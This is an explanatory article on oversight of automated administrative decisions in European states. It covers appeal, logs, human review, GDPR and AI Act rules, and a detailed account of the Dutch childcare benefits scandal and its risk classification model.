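# Oversight of automated administrative decisions in small digital states

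## Automated decisions by public agencies and the ways to check them

An administrative decision is a binding ruling by a public agency on one person's rights or duties, such as a building permit, a tax bill or the refusal of a benefit. Agencies issue millions of these rulings and have used computers for decades to calculate the amounts involved. In many fields, software now also reads the application, fetches the facts from government registers, applies the rule and sends the letter, without any official looking at the individual case.

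The Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Estonia have gone further than most countries in automating administrative decisions. In each of them, courts, parliaments or ombudsmen (independent officers who investigate agencies and recommend remedies, but usually cannot impose them) have had to deal with the results. When software treats someone wrongly, the people who notice are often not the people with the power to put it right, and the correction sometimes comes years later.

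### One benefit claim, three uses of software

Maria, an invented claimant, earns €1,400 a month and pays €600 in rent. Her country's housing allowance pays 80% of the first €500 of rent, minus 20% of any income above €1,000. She should get €400 minus €80, or €320 a month.

In a fully automated decision, software issues the ruling and no official takes part in the individual case. Suppose Maria applies for a benefit online, and the system retrieves her household, lease and wage data from three registers and issues an award within seconds. That month, her employer paid her a one-off bonus of €1,200, which the law does not count as income, but entered it in the payroll file as ordinary wages. The system therefore uses an income of €2,600 and awards her €80. It has applied the right formula to a wrong figure, and it will do the same to everyone whose employer fills in the file that way.

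Risk selection is the use of software to choose which people or files officials will investigate, without deciding the cases themselves. An agency might train a model on old claims in which inspectors found mistakes, score all current claims, and send the 500 highest to its inspectors. Suppose a claimant is selected because her income suddenly jumped. The agency has made no decision she can appeal, yet she must produce bank statements and may have to wait for her money. Inspectors also find mistakes only in the claims they check, so if the agency retrains the model on their findings, it will keep selecting the same kinds of people.

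Software can also advise an official, for example by recommending a rejection and briefly giving reasons. The official then decides whether to sign. The law treats this as a human decision, but whether the official really makes it depends on how much time they have, what other information they can see, and what happens to colleagues who often disagree with the software. A persistent concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

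Fully automated decisions are not sharply distinct from proposals that an official approves or from risk scores. An official who signs 200 proposals a day is making decisions that are close to fully automated, and a risk score that freezes a payment is in effect a decision, though not formally one. A good deal of litigation concerns how to classify such cases.

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of steps, such as querying registers or sending messages, to reach a goal. An agent handling Maria's claim might detect the odd wage figure, write to the employer, correct the record and issue the award, even though no programmer had specified that sequence.

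### Discretion and undefined legal concepts

The housing allowance formula suits a computer. Plenty of administrative law does not look like that.

An undefined legal concept is a statutory term, such as "good reason", that officials must interpret for each case. For example, a statute may excuse people who report a change in their rent late if they have a good reason. A programmer can list accepted reasons, such as a hospital stay, a death in the family, or an outage of the agency's website, but the list will miss a woman whose former partner had taken her phone and papers. Adding more reasons won't fully solve the problem, because legislators tend to choose an open term when they know they cannot foresee every case.

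Discretion, by contrast, is the freedom a law gives an agency to choose between several lawful outcomes. Estonia's general law on how agencies must proceed, the *Administrative Procedure Act* (Riigikogu, 2001), describes it as an authorisation to consider making a resolution or to choose between different ones. The agency must use that freedom for its intended purpose and take account of the relevant facts and legitimate interests. If the agency has overpaid Maria, it might be able to reclaim everything at once, accept instalments, or waive the debt. A program that always reclaims the full amount will often produce an outcome that an official could lawfully have chosen, but nobody has chosen it. Courts in several European systems treat the failure to weigh anything as a legal error, whatever the result.

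The same Estonian act requires an agency to establish the relevant facts and, where necessary, to collect evidence on its own initiative. This duty is also hard to reconcile with software that only reads registers. The system in Maria's case, for example, could not look into the bonus.

There is still a serious case for fixed rules, which treat like cases alike. Officials with discretion can be tired or prejudiced, and agencies already issue internal guidelines that reduce much of that discretion to something close to fixed rules. The usual compromise is to let software decide clear cases and send the rest to an official. Germany adopted a strict version in its general procedure law in 2017, which lets an agency fully automate a decision only where a specific legal provision allows it and the law leaves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. The weak point of any such scheme is the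 sorting, because if software also does that, it will treat an unusual case that nobody foresaw as an ordinary one. Language models change the problem somewhat, since a model can read a person's letter and assess whether the reason in it is good, but it does so without a rule that anyone could have inspected in advance.

### Four checks and their limits

**Appeal** in most countries begins with an objection, a request that the agency reconsider its decision. Only then can the person appeal to a court or independent tribunal. Courts can annul a decision, which makes appeal the strongest check in an individual case. But it depends entirely on the person affected, who has to notice that the amount is wrong, guess why, and think the difference worth disputing. People who receive too much seldom complain, people selected by a risk model have no decision to challenge, and small errors spread over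 thousands of households may never reach a judge. When a case does reach one, the judgment corrects that person's award but does not itself change the program.

A **log** is a stored record of what data a system read, what it did, when, and on whose authority. The log in Maria's case would show that the system took the figure of €2,600 from the payroll file. More usefully, an auditor could search the logs for every other claimant with the same pattern, and no other check covers so many cases with so little effort. But logs reveal errors only if someone reads them. They also omit facts that were never entered in a register, and a log can be complete and accurate even when the rule the system applied is unlawful.

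**Human review** is a check by an official with the power, information and time to change the outcome. If the official lacks any one of these, the review achieves little. A reviewer can ring the employer and add facts to the file that are not in the registers, which makes human review the obvious remedy for the "good reason" problem. But even a careful reviewer sees one file at a time, and in a single file an award of €80 to a person with an income of €2,600 looks plausible.

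**Legal accountability** means legal consequences for the state, an agency or an official: annulment, damages, fines, discipline or prosecution. It usually comes last and uncovers little by itself, though a lawsuit or criminal inquiry can force an agency to disclose files it would rather withhold. Its main use is to give agencies a reason to run the other checks properly. Software makes it harder to apply because the ministry wrote the rule, a government IT centre ordered the system, a contractor coded it, and the official named on the letter never saw the case, so each can blame the next.

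Auditors, journalists and ombudsmen also check automated decisions. They can rarely correct one, but they can compare thousands of files, which Maria and her judge are unlikely to do.

### Why small digital states automate early

"Small" is relative here, since Estonia has about 1.4 million people and the Netherlands about 18 million. Small states face pressure to automate because they have to run roughly the same number of schemes as large ones with far fewer officials. A housing allowance statute, for example, is as long for one million residents as for eighty million.

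A digital state tends to have the data that automated decisions need. Sweden gave its residents a single personal identity number in 1947, and Denmark did the same in 1968. The Netherlands introduced its present citizen service number in 2007. When every register uses the same number, an agency can match a person's wage record to their lease with a simple lookup. Estonia has built its digital government around linked registers of this kind. Where registers do not share a number, agencies match names and addresses and employ people to resolve the mismatches.

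These advantages weaken the checks on automated decisions. A wrong entry in one register affects every agency that uses it. The same few companies build systems for several agencies, so a design mistake can also be repeated across them. The few people in the country who could audit a system properly may have helped build it or may hope for the next contract. A small population brings few lawsuits, so judges get fewer chances to say what the law requires of a new system.

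### The common European rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to public agencies as well as companies since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article allows such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Agencies mostly rely on authorisation by law. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The right covers only human beings, so a company that loses a permit through an automated decision has to rely on national law.

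An agency might try to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a signature and calling the decision human. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly prevented this in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the third party receiving it "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank could not explain a score it had not produced and SCHUFA would not have owed an explanation for a decision it had not made. The Court also held that national laws authorising automated decisions must guarantee at least human intervention, a chance to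 be heard and a way to contest the outcome.

How far this applies to government is not settled. If one agency scores claimants and another nearly always follows the score, the situation closely resembles a loan refused because of a score. Risk selection is harder to classify because a high score leads to an investigation, and an investigation alone arguably does not affect someone as a refused loan does. A payment freeze triggered by a score looks much more like a decision.

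In February 2025 the Court ruled on what explanation people can demand for an automated decision (C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court read this as a right to learn, in concise and intelligible form, which procedure and principles were actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests. Maria, for example, would see the error in her case at once if she were told that with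 a recorded income of €1,400 she would have received €320.

### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Five of the Act's articles correspond closely to the checks on Maria's claim.

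Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore its output, and stop it, according to the amended text on the European Commission's page *Article 14*. Awareness of automation bias is a modest demand. The Act has a stricter rule that two competent people must separately confirm a result, but it applies to remote biometric identification, not to decisions about benefits.

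Article 26 sets out the duties of the "deployer", the body that uses the system. According to the European Commission's summary, *Article 26*, deployers must provide competent oversight, inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions and keep logs for at least six months, and public authorities must also ensure that the system is registered in an EU database. Six months is short because agencies may reclaim benefits years after paying them. By then, the log that would clear the claimant could be gone, unless other law requires the agency to keep it longer.

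Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a high-risk system. The 2026 amendment, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets them reuse parts of a data protection assessment they have already made. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's page *Article 86*, the deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

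Much government software falls outside these rules. The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, such as Maria's allowance formula. Annex III does not list permits in general either. In its discussion of systems that are not high-risk, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law usually called the AI Omnibus, mentions eligibility and risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences as a possible source of bias. It now allows agencies to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct such bias, but does not require them to look for it.

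The Omnibus also moved the dates. High-risk duties for Annex III systems were due on 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisors. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amending regulation together give this picture for a public agency:

| Date | What begins to apply |
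|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including social scoring; AI literacy of staff |
| 2 August 2026 | General application of the Act, including transparency rules for systems such as chatbots |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12, 14, 26 and 27 for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, four of the five articles bind no agency. The Omnibus has also softened the literacy duty, one of the few rules in force that affect the officials who review machine output. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff have sufficient knowledge and need only help them develop it. FPF, a think tank on privacy law, also found in July 2026 that only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of their central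 contact point for supervision.

A benefit-scoring system that goes into service in November 2027 can run until August 2030 before the high-risk duties apply to it, provided nobody significantly changes its design. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the grace period depends on the date of the first unit of a given type and model, so a supplier could keep selling the unchanged product to more agencies after December 2027. In a country where a few suppliers serve the whole government, the exemption could cover a lot of software.

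Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk only start to apply in December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. According to an essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, the right is unlikely to achieve much in any case, because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by its GDPR equivalent. That is persuasive for fully automated decisions, but less so where an official signs, because Article 86 covers any decision taken on the basis of the system's output, not "solely" automated ones. If an official had refused Maria last week based on a model's output, and had really considered her file, the GDPR's rules on automated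 decisions would probably not help her. She would have to rely on whatever duty to give reasons her own country's law imposes.

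## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between about 2012 and 2018, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 parents on childcare benefit as fraudsters. The estimate appears in *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), a study of how parliament and the courts supervised the agency. Many of these parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

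The algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal discriminated, but the size of the families' debts was set by a statute and by an interpretation of it that predated the algorithm. People outside the Netherlands mostly know the affair as one in which a racist algorithm ruined families.

### Advances first, checks later

Dutch parents who work or study can get back part of what they pay for registered childcare. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the state pays a third of the cost for high-income families and up to 96% for low-income families. About 583,000 households were receiving the benefit in 2020. Toeslagen, the benefits division of the tax authority, has run the scheme since September 2005 under the Awir, a general law on income-dependent benefits.

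Parents estimate their income and the hours of care they will need, and Toeslagen pays them a monthly advance based on those estimates. After the year ends, it calculates what they were entitled to and settles the difference, as Rijksoverheid's *Verbetertraject kinderopvangtoeslag* (2019) explains. Toeslagen has to start paying the advance within eight weeks of the application, usually before anyone has checked it. Politicians chose this order so that parents would not have to pay the nursery first and wait for their money.

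They also knew that many estimates would be wrong, and left that risk with the parents. Poor families bore most of it because the state covered most of their childcare bills. A family reimbursed for 96% of a €15,000 bill receives €14,400 in advances that it may have to repay.

The Council of State advises on bills, and its judicial division is the highest court for benefit disputes. When the Awir was still a bill, the Council warned that the law needed a hardship clause, which would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. Most Dutch social security laws have one. The government left the clause out, and members of parliament did not insist on it.

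### How a €500 gap became a €9,000 debt

The first of two rules that turned small errors into large debts was that parents had to prove they had paid the whole childcare bill, at the time or shortly afterwards. Parents who had paid only part of it were entitled to nothing for that year. An internal memo for the state secretary, Ministerie van Financiën's *Notitie n.a.v. uitspraak Raad van State over kinderopvangtoeslag* (2019), describes how strictly the Council of State applied this rule. In early 2018 the Council upheld the loss of a full year's benefit because a parent had left €190 of a €17,062 bill unpaid. It tolerated only what it called rounding differences, such as €48 on €5,800.

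The other rule, Article 26 of the Awir, provides that a person who has received too much owes the amount "in full". Until October 2019, the Council of State read this as requiring Toeslagen to reclaim everything, whatever the circumstances.

In December 2019, the state secretary for finance, Menno Snel, gave parliament a worked example (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2019). A family with an income of €35,000 is entitled to 90% of its childcare costs. The nursery charges €10,000, so the family receives €9,000 in advances, but it pays the nursery only €9,500. Under the old method, the family was entitled to nothing and had to repay all €9,000, while still owing the nursery €500. Under the method Snel was announcing, the family is entitled to 90% of the €9,500 it paid, or €8,550, and repays €450.

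Parents were required to pay their own share because otherwise a childminder could bill the state for care that nobody wanted or provided. But a proportional calculation addresses this risk almost as well, since parents receive no benefit for bills they have not paid.

### One mother's debt of €34,566

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State ruled in the case of a mother of five on a minimum income (published with a commentary by Drahmann and Jongkind, 2020). In 2010 a childminding agency, which places children with childminders in private homes, had applied for childcare benefit in her name. The advance payments went to the agency's own bank account. She told the court that hardly any childcare had taken place, and no one contradicted her.

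| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Toeslagen pays €34,566 in advances for her five children |
| 24 August 2011 | It sets her entitlement to zero because she has not answered repeated requests for information about the costs, and demands the money back |
| 17 March 2016 | The tax authority's collection office agrees to leave her a protected minimum income |
| 24 March 2017 | Toeslagen rejects her objection |
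| 22 February 2018 | The district court in The Hague rejects her appeal |
| 23 October 2019 | The Council of State annuls the decision on her objection |

At €100 a month, she would have needed almost 29 years to repay the debt. Meanwhile, criminal courts had convicted two people from the childminding agency of offences connected with false applications, including hers. She asked Toeslagen to recover the money from those two. It replied that applicants remain responsible no matter who fills in the form, and that it could recover money from the bank account holder only for benefit years from 2014 onward.

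The Council of State agreed about the provision, but found it disproportionate to make the victim of a crime repay the full sum. It did not set a new amount, but gave Toeslagen 26 weeks to decide again, more than eight years after the original demand. Toeslagen had not used a risk model to select her, as it only started using one in 2013, two years after it sent her the bill.

### Investigating whole groups of parents

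In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses, opened bank accounts for them, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. In a debate, Parliament demanded a tougher approach to fraud. According to Bouwmeester, both chambers unanimously passed a stricter fraud law within six months, although the Council of State had warned that it would weaken claimants' legal position.

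The same year, the tax authority set up a team known as CAF to find "facilitators", people who organised benefit fraud for others. In practice, the team mostly investigated childminding agencies and nurseries. It then passed its findings to Toeslagen, which investigated the parents who used these providers. By late 2019, the ministry had counted 167 CAF cases involving benefits.

The best-known of these is CAF 11. Toeslagen suspected a childminding agency of fraud and decided that from 1 September 2014 it would stop paying the benefit to about 232 families who used the agency. According to the national ombudsman's 2017 report *Geen powerplay maar fairplay* ("No power play but fair play"), Toeslagen told the parents by letter that it was stopping the benefit and only then asked them for evidence. In October and November it also reclaimed the benefit for the first eight months of 2014 from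 nearly all of them, and in many cases the benefit for 2012 or 2013 as well. In February 2015 the investigators concluded that they had no fraud case against the agency, but the families' debts remained.

Suddenly stopping the benefit could itself create the debt. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, reported on one of these families, who could not pay for childcare from September to December because the benefit had ended. Toeslagen then held that the family had not paid all its childcare costs for 2014 and reclaimed the money for the months before September too.

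Officials also used nationality in these investigations. In July 2013 an official ordered a monthly list of every applicant's nationality, to see whether claims from any group were rising. In another case, according to Amnesty International, an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Officials ordered these searches themselves, and the risk model was not involved.

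### The risk classification model

Most of what is known about the model comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The authority's inspectors visited Toeslagen twice, questioned staff and obtained eight versions of the model's scorecard.

Toeslagen's computers calculated each award and produced a draft decision. The risk classification model then picked out drafts that an official should look at before they became final. It worked roughly like this:

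1. Staff trained the model on past applications that Toeslagen had marked as correct or incorrect.
2. The training produced a scorecard, which assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare.
3. Each month the model scored all new applications and changes and gave each a total between 0 and 1. An application got a high score only if several indicators pointed the same way.
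4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials. Toeslagen also told the ombudsman that in principle its staff checked everything above 0.8.
5. Staff added new examples of correct and incorrect applications and trained the model again. Indicators could then change in weight, appear or disappear.

A high score usually delayed the payment and led to a request for documents. The director of Toeslagen told the inspectors that the purpose was to catch mistakes early and so spare parents a large bill after the end of the year. This aim was sensible because Toeslagen paid benefits before checking claims.

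One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The May 2018 scorecard gave 8 points for one nationality value, −1 for the other, and 8 for missing data. The director confirmed that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could not produce a high score alone. The scorecards show that the model used this indicator from March 2016 until October 2018, and the tax authority said it had been in use since 2013. Although nobody had decided that the indicator was unlawful, Toeslagen then dropped it because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

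Toeslagen had a lawful reason to consider nationality. Foreigners can receive the benefit only if they reside lawfully in the Netherlands, and the possible grounds for residence depend partly on nationality. But the model checked only whether applicants were Dutch, not whether they resided lawfully, so a German nurse entitled to the benefit got the same points as someone whose permit had expired. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens therefore found the indicator both unnecessary and discriminatory. The government later told Amnesty that a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor, which is hard to accept because the answer changed the score.

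The training method had a weakness unrelated to nationality. An application counted as "incorrect" if officials had found it so under the law as they applied it, which denied the entire benefit to a parent who was €190 short. The model could not distinguish such a parent from a fraudster unless the training examples separated the two. Retraining may also have reinforced any earlier habit of checking foreign parents more often, though the surviving documents do not show how strongly.

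### What the model did and what it did not do

If Toeslagen had never built the model, the mother of five would still have owed €34,566, because her case predates it. The CAF 11 families would still have lost their benefit, because investigators picked their childminding agency and Toeslagen stopped the benefit for every family on the agency's books. If Toeslagen had kept the model but calculated entitlement proportionally, a foreign parent with €500 unpaid would have owed €450. That parent would still have been more likely to face a check and a delayed payment, which is discrimination and can do real damage to a family without savings.

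The numbers also suggest that the model played a small part in the scandal. If officials checked 100 applications a month, the model sent them about 7,000 between 2013 and 2018, far fewer than the 26,000 parents in Bouwmeester's estimate. Some of those applications must have contained real errors. The 7,000 is a rough figure, since the rule about scores above 0.8 may have added more. Amnesty's report did much to make the model famous, but Amnesty also calls it a small part of the scandal, though an important and neglected one.

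Even careful accounts confuse the model with the manual work of officials. The scorecards show that the model counted a Dutch citizen with a Moroccan passport as Dutch, although Bouwmeester writes that it treated a second nationality as a risk indicator. Second nationalities did appear in the agency's systems, and the government's internal auditor found that staff had looked them up in CAF cases. Parents with two passports therefore had good reason to feel that officials were singling them out, but officials did this by hand, not through the model. The model was also unrelated to SyRI, a data-linking system against welfare fraud that a Dutch court stopped in 2020.

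Officials caused a third kind of harm, which neither the statute nor the software required. Toeslagen usually let people repay in instalments, but not if they had acted with intent or gross negligence. According to Amnesty International, to get through thousands of requests for payment plans, staff assumed intent or gross negligence without looking at the case if a parent already labelled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000. The whole debt then fell due at once. The family in Snel's example, which owed €9,000 because of a €500 gap, would have been far above the threshold.

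Officials also had a financial motive to reclaim benefits in full. The anti-fraud work had to recover enough to cover its own costs, so reclaiming the full amount helped to justify the team responsible.

### Officials who reviewed without reasons

An official who opened a file selected by the model could see the application and phone the parent, but could not see which indicators had produced the score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that the person handling the case did not know why the system had selected it.

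This weakened human review, because reviewers who didn't know the reason for a high score couldn't judge whether it was a bad one, or notice that nationality was contributing. An unexplained high score also encourages reviewers to search for something wrong, which is a form of automation bias. Toeslagen then asked parents for evidence without explaining what it doubted. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a reviewer who searched long enough had a good chance of finding something wrong.

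Better information would have helped with the discrimination. But even an attentive, unprejudiced official who knew everything about the model would have set the benefit to zero for a parent who really was €190 short, and the highest court would have agreed. Human review can correct software that departs from the rules, but the larger problem in this case was the rule itself.

### Records that proved something, and records that were gone

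The scorecards were among the few records in this affair that served their purpose. They allowed the inspectors to establish what the model had used, and for how long, without relying on the agency's own account.

In July 2017 the tax authority told the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits department, admitted that these statements were wrong or incomplete.

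Toeslagen had not documented the training of the model before March 2016. An employee had deleted the nationality searches, citing the GDPR, so the inspectors could not establish whether the monthly lists ordered in 2013 were ever made or how they were used. Nobody outside the agency had asked to see the scorecards before the investigation, when the model had been in use for about six years.

### Objections and incomplete files

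The mother of five waited more than five years for an answer to her objection. The ombudsman found long delays in the CAF 11 cases too. Some parents missed the chance to object because the letter that stopped their benefit did not look like a decision. In March 2017 the Council of State held that parents could not have been expected to know they had to object to the letter.

To contest a decision, parents needed to know what evidence Toeslagen held against them. In July 2019 a court in Rotterdam ordered Toeslagen to give a parent the complete file on the investigation into her childminding agency. Toeslagen appealed against that part of the judgment. According to the government's letter to the Tweede Kamer (2019), the lower house of parliament, the file contained private information about other people, and it was unclear what a complete file included. These are fair concerns when one investigation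 covers hundreds of families, but without the file the parent could not see the basis of the suspicion against her.

Later that year, 19 parents in Rotterdam received their files, with large passages blacked out and a standard letter instead of the personal explanation they had been promised. Snel admitted in his December 2019 letter that the files did not answer the parents' questions. In some files, staff had failed to black out other people's private data, so Toeslagen had to report a data breach.

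### The court that held the line until 2019

For years, appeals worked against the parents, although they should have been their best protection. According to Bouwmeester, some lower courts tried to interpret the law more leniently, but the Council of State consistently overruled them.

Van Ettekoven, who was president of the Council's judicial division, later wrote that it had approved the all-or-nothing approach in 2011 because of the wording of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time. He conceded that the court stayed in this "strict groove" for too long and could have helped correct the failure earlier. As late as July 2018, the court held that reclaiming childcare benefit did not interfere with a mother's right to family life (Barkhuysen and Van Emmerik, 2019).

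The October 2019 rulings suggest that the law was less strict than it had been taken to be. The Council of State kept to the words of Article 26 but now read them as setting what the parent owes, not how much Toeslagen must collect. That left room for the general duty in Dutch administrative law to weigh interests and avoid disproportionate harm. A second ruling on the same day allowed a proportional calculation of entitlement. The court said it changed course because many cases had shown it how badly families suffered, and because of reports by the ombudsman and a scientific council that advises the government. Some legal scholars hold that the law had allowed this all along, while others blame the legislature for a draconian statute. Both can be right, since a hardship clause would have made the strict reading much harder to defend.

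Meanwhile, the court and the agency reinforced each other. At a hearing in one CAF 11 case in October 2018, a judge suggested that the bank statements showed enough payments for 2013. The state's lawyer promised to have them checked again within two weeks. Toeslagen found a gap of €115 and still denied the whole year's benefit. The Ministerie van Financiën later defended this by saying the case law allowed nothing else. The parent had lost in the lower court on both disputed years but won in April 2019, as Snel (2019) told parliament.

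That victory helped few other parents. The ministry's lawyers thought that the milder reading applied to open cases and that final decisions should normally stand. The state secretary could make an exception, but the lawyers noted that this was unusual. Parents who had given up earlier, or who had followed the case law and never appealed, did not benefit.

### Two warnings in 2017

On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled in a CAF 11 case that Toeslagen had broken the rules by stopping a benefit before giving the parent a chance to supply evidence. A few days later Sandra Palmen, a senior legal adviser in the agency, concluded in a memo to its management that Toeslagen had acted reprehensibly in CAF 11 and should compensate the parents. The managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. In December 2024 Palmen became the state secretary responsible for compensating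 the victims.

In August 2017 the ombudsman published his report, recommending that Toeslagen follow the legal procedure before stopping a benefit, tell parents exactly which documents were missing, apologise to the families and compensate them, and test old cases against the March ruling. The Belastingdienst (the Dutch tax authority) replied that November that since July 2016 it had no longer stopped benefits during an investigation. In a follow-up letter in 2018, it reported that it had rechecked 55 closed files and had received three claims for damages, all of which it had rejected.

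The warnings changed how the agency treated new cases, but could not make it reopen old ones or pay for the damage. The adviser had no power over her managers, and the ombudsman can only make recommendations. The ombudsman's report had one delayed effect, as the Council of State cited it among other sources when it changed course two years later.

### How the affair came out

The people who uncovered the affair were mostly outside the system of checks, or were unusually persistent in using it. In 2016 a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered that the tax authority was listing parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after half of its parents lost their benefit, nearly all of them of foreign descent. Nextens reported that complaints from these two businesses prompted the data protection investigation. The businesses could see a pattern that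 a single parent could not, because many families came to them with the same letter.

The lawyer Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the Eindhoven agency, took CAF 11 cases to court one by one. In July 2017 the Christian Democrat Pieter Omtzigt, whose party was in the governing coalition for most of these years, began asking the government about the stopped benefits. The government's answer (Omtzigt and Wiebes, 2017, *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*) confirmed that Toeslagen used to stop payments on strong suspicion. Omtzigt and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party pursued the issue for years. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer (2019), Leijten called the affair Kafka and objected that automated selection could put people on a blacklist without any right of appeal.

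From 2018 the journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained and published documents. The government appointed an advisory committee, the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, under the former minister Piet Hein Donner. Its interim report in November 2019, *Omzien in verwondering* ("Looking back in amazement"), described an institutional bias in the CAF 11 case. Snel resigned on 18 December, the day after sending parliament his worked example.

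A parliamentary committee then questioned ministers and officials under oath. Its report of December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament for laws that could not do justice to individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding them. It also found that ministers had informed parliament poorly. They had routinely withheld documents on the grounds that the documents contained officials' personal opinions on policy.

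### Resignation, fines and no prosecution

Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before scheduled elections. After the elections, the same four parties formed another cabinet under Rutte.

The data protection authority fined the minister of finance, who was legally responsible for the data, €2.75 million, relying on the findings of its earlier investigation (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). Computable, a Dutch IT news site, listed among the violations the agency's failure to delete the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which it should have done in January 2014. In April 2022 the authority imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over FSV, a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Such fines go to the treasury, so the state was in effect paying itself. The two fines established publicly that the practices were illegal, but it is hard to see how they could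 deter a ministry.

Nobody has faced trial over the scandal. In May 2020 the ministry reported possible crimes by officials to the public prosecutor, including discrimination and a form of extortion. Prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they would not open a criminal investigation. Dutch law largely shields the state from prosecution for its core tasks. Officials have no such general immunity, but they commit this kind of extortion only if they know the money is not owed. That would have been difficult to prove because the country's highest administrative court was ruling at the time that the money was owed.

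A second parliamentary inquiry, by the Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, looked beyond childcare benefit at fraud policy in general and held 40 public hearings. The committee published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. It held all three branches of government responsible. In its view, lawmakers had erased the distinction between a mistake and fraud, agencies had broken the law, and judges had ignored the devastating effects of policies that they knew about. It also criticised MPs and journalists for demanding ever tougher action, although both had helped expose the affair.

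The committee recommended abolishing the benefits system and giving people a right to personal contact with the government. It wanted the state to be legally accountable for discrimination and the data protection authority to have a larger budget. It also proposed moving the Council of State's judicial division into the ordinary judiciary, so that the body that advises on laws would no longer judge disputes about them. The committee warned that the patterns behind the scandal remained and that it could happen again.

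### Compensation

The first payments went to the CAF 11 families in December 2019. More than 200 parents were due up to €20,000 and over 70 were due more, with a maximum of €66,000. These sums covered the corrected benefit, fixed amounts for material and emotional damage, and collection costs.

The number of known victims soon rose sharply. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused, regardless of the amount lost. By June 2021, according to Amnesty International, 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. When registration closed at the end of 2023, close to 70,000 parents had applied, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The cabinet had reserved €500 million for compensation in March 2020, but within a few years its estimate of the cost had grown to more than ten times that amount.

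The flat payment of €30,000 was meant to be quick, and for many parents it was. But it also attracted more applications for staff to assess. Parents can ask for a full review of every benefit year, and those with larger losses can apply to a separate committee. Reviewers have to reconstruct events from ten or more years ago using the same files that parents had struggled to obtain. In 2021 consultants and journalists were already describing the operation as close to unworkable, partly because politicians kept changing what it had to deliver. A Ghanaian mother whom officials had selected for her nationality could receive the same amount as a Dutch mother who had lost a receipt, and Amnesty objected that the scheme paid nothing specifically for discrimination.

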